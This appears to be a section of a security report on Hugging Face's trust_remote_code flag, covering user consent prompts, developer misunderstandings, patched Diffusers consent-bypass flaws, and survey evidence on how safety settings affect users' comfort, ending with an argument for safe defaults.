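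### What the flag asks of a user

If a model needs custom code and the user hasn't set the flag, Transformers displays a message that the code "must be executed to correctly load the model". The message links to the repository and ends with a yes-or-no question about running the code, which defaults to no.

To decide sensibly whether to run a repository's custom code, the user has to find the Python files, understand them and judge whether to trust their author. Hugging Face's security policy for Transformers tells users to do this every time. It also recommends pinning one version, or "revision", of the repository, because otherwise the author can change the code later. The message asking for permission to run the code is the same for harmless and malicious repositories.

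Answering "no" stops the model from loading and doesn't provide a safer way to use it. Someone who has already chosen a model and written a program around it will probably treat the message as instructions for fixing an error. Colab's warning about other people's notebooks has the same weakness, since a user who heeds it can't run the notebook.

Developers also have good reasons to answer in advance the question of whether to run a model's custom code. llama.cpp's *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run* sets the flag in a script that loads a model in its original format, because some models need custom code and because this avoids the question. Anyone who later uses the script consents without knowing it. On a server, there may be nobody to answer. One app on Hugging Face crashed at this question while trying to load a Microsoft model, and its author could fix it only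 by setting the flag beforehand or choosing another model.

### What developers misunderstand

Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and two forums for discussions of the flag and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, and kept 612. Of these, 519 were GitHub issues or proposed code changes, so the sample mostly reflects the views of people who develop software or report problems with it. Two researchers judged which discussions were relevant, with only moderate agreement, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

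Many complaints had little to do with security. Models failed to load, other software didn't pass the flag on, or a hosting service refused to run outside code. But the researchers also found three misunderstandings:

- Some developers thought the flag only allowed the software to load descriptive information about a model. In fact it lets the repository's code run with the user's permissions.
- Some confused the flag with pinning a revision, although a pinned revision can still contain malicious code.
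- Some assumed that the flag worked the same way for every model and library.

Other developers understood the danger and wanted to avoid the flag. Some copied a model's files and edited them by hand, or changed the library so it no longer required the flag. Avoiding the flag doesn't make the code safer unless the developer also reads it.

### Three flaws in Diffusers

Even users who always refuse custom code depend on the software to enforce that choice. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library has about seven million downloads a month.

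Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first read the repository's settings and list of files, and stopped if it found custom code that the user hadn't allowed. It then downloaded the rest, identified the code the model needed and ran it. The second stage did not repeat the check, so an attacker could bypass it with code that Diffusers found only in the second stage.

| Flaw | Why the first stage missed the code | Severity, out of 10 |
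|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | The two stages used different rules to recognise custom code | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The attacker changed the repository between the two stages | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | The code was in a second repository or a local folder that the first stage didn't check | 8.8 |

With the first flaw, the model could still work normally, so the victim might not notice anything. The second was much harder to exploit because the attacker had only about 0.3 seconds to make the change, but someone who controlled a popular repository could have tried repeatedly and caught a small share of the people downloading it. The third worked even if the user had explicitly turned the flag off, according to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026).

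Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, nearly three months before Zaban and Shani published their account. They date the release to 30 April 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. The new version checks for consent at the point where it loads the code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the developers advised people who couldn't update to use only trusted sources and to look for unexpected Python files before loading a model. Zaban and Shani report no real attacks that used the flaws.

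Version 0.42.1 of diffusers fixed another way around the flag on 27 October, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers that let an attacker change the code after the user had agreed to run it. Transformers displayed a warning about the new version but ran it anyway. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, describes versions of Transformers that downloaded and saved some custom code before asking for consent. Hugging Face's *Require trust_remote_code to run a local-directory custom_generate* fixes a case where Transformers trusted any code in a local folder, even if the folder was a copy of a stranger's repository.

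### How safety labels affect people

There is some evidence about how people react to safety settings, but not about whether they read the code. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. They did not tell participants that the survey was about security. They showed them four short programs that load a shared model, two using Keras and two using PyTorch. Each pair differed only in whether a protective setting was on. Participants rated their comfort from 1 to 10 and explained any discomfort.

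| Setting | Average comfort, off → on | Worried that the model could run harmful code, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode | 4.5 → 7.8 | 44 → 8 of 53 people |
| PyTorch, weights_only | 5.9 → 7.0 | 28 → 13 of 53 people |

Chance is unlikely to explain either increase in comfort (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and p = 0.005 for PyTorch). Some increase is reasonable, because both settings block some attacks. But Digregorio and colleagues found several ways around Keras's safe mode. With an older file format, Keras ignored the setting without warning. When they reported this, Google's security team replied that it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. Keras's developers still fixed the problem in version 3.11.3.

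The larger effect for Keras may come partly from the word "safe" in the setting's name. However, the researchers also told participants that the restricted PyTorch program needed a separate definition of the model, possibly from shared code. That requirement could have made participants less comfortable regardless of the name.

In the same survey, 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face. This confidence is only partly justified. When the researchers uploaded two attack files in Skops, a format for sharing models made with the scikit-learn library, Hugging Face labelled both "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format.

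The survey was small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and professional contacts. It measured how participants felt about a program shown on a page but did not measure what they would do with a model they needed for work.

### No experiments with notebook users

A single search in December 2026 found no experiment or survey on whether people read a notebook's code or heed a warning before running it, though one may exist. The closest evidence is the survey cited by Chen and Pattabiraman, in which most participants admitted to using outside code without inspecting it. That survey did not test warnings, and people may not report their own habits accurately.

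In *Colab security and permissions*, a thread on the forum of the online course fast.ai, a user asks about a "scary message" in Colab. A reply signed Conwyn explains that a notebook could get access to everything in the user's Google Drive, and advises clicking anyway if that is acceptable. The advice is sensible for someone whose Drive holds only pictures of cats and dogs, the example Conwyn gives, but it doesn't include reading the code. This single exchange can't show what most users do.

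In a simple experiment, researchers could give volunteers a realistic task and a notebook with a harmless cell that stands in for a payload, then record who opens the cell, who runs it and how long they wait. They could show different warnings to randomly chosen groups to test whether any of the warnings changes behaviour.

### Inspection by users or safe defaults

Hugging Face's policy puts much of the responsibility on users. Its supporters argue that users choose to run somebody else's code and should know what they are running. In *Security considerations for trust_remote_code=True*, a GitHub discussion about Diffusers, one participant calls the flag "soft" consent and worries about people copying it from tutorials. Another replies that nobody should copy code into a production system without fully understanding it.

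Inspection is fairly practical because the 67,009 files that can run during loading average only about 1.5 per repository. A programmer who read the code of the fake Qwen2 models would probably have noticed that it installed another program. But a careful attacker can hide the harm much better, as Li and colleagues did in an attack that AI reviewers missed. People also need to know that code is about to run before they can inspect it. Some of the developers in the discussions did not know, and the Diffusers flaws could hide it from anyone.

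The alternative is for platforms and libraries to make the safe option the default. PyTorch did this for pickles by restricting what they can do during loading. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that, among 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickles, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the restricted mode could not load. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Some library developers therefore turn the restriction off to keep their users' models working, and those users may not realise that they have lost the protection.

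Even so, the default protects people who load the other 85% of these repositories, and they don't have to read anything. Refusing custom code by default causes even less disruption, because over 98% of Hugging Face repositories don't have any. For the rest, users need an option besides running the code or giving up on the model. Developers in the discussions asked library maintainers to add the code for more models to the standard software, where the maintainers could review it once for everyone. Running the remaining code in isolation would let people try a model without exposing their files.

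Safe defaults therefore seem to be the better main protection, with inspection for the exceptions, although nobody has compared the two in an experiment. A notebook can't simply block code by default, so the nearest equivalent is to open a stranger's notebook on a separate machine that has no private data or keys.
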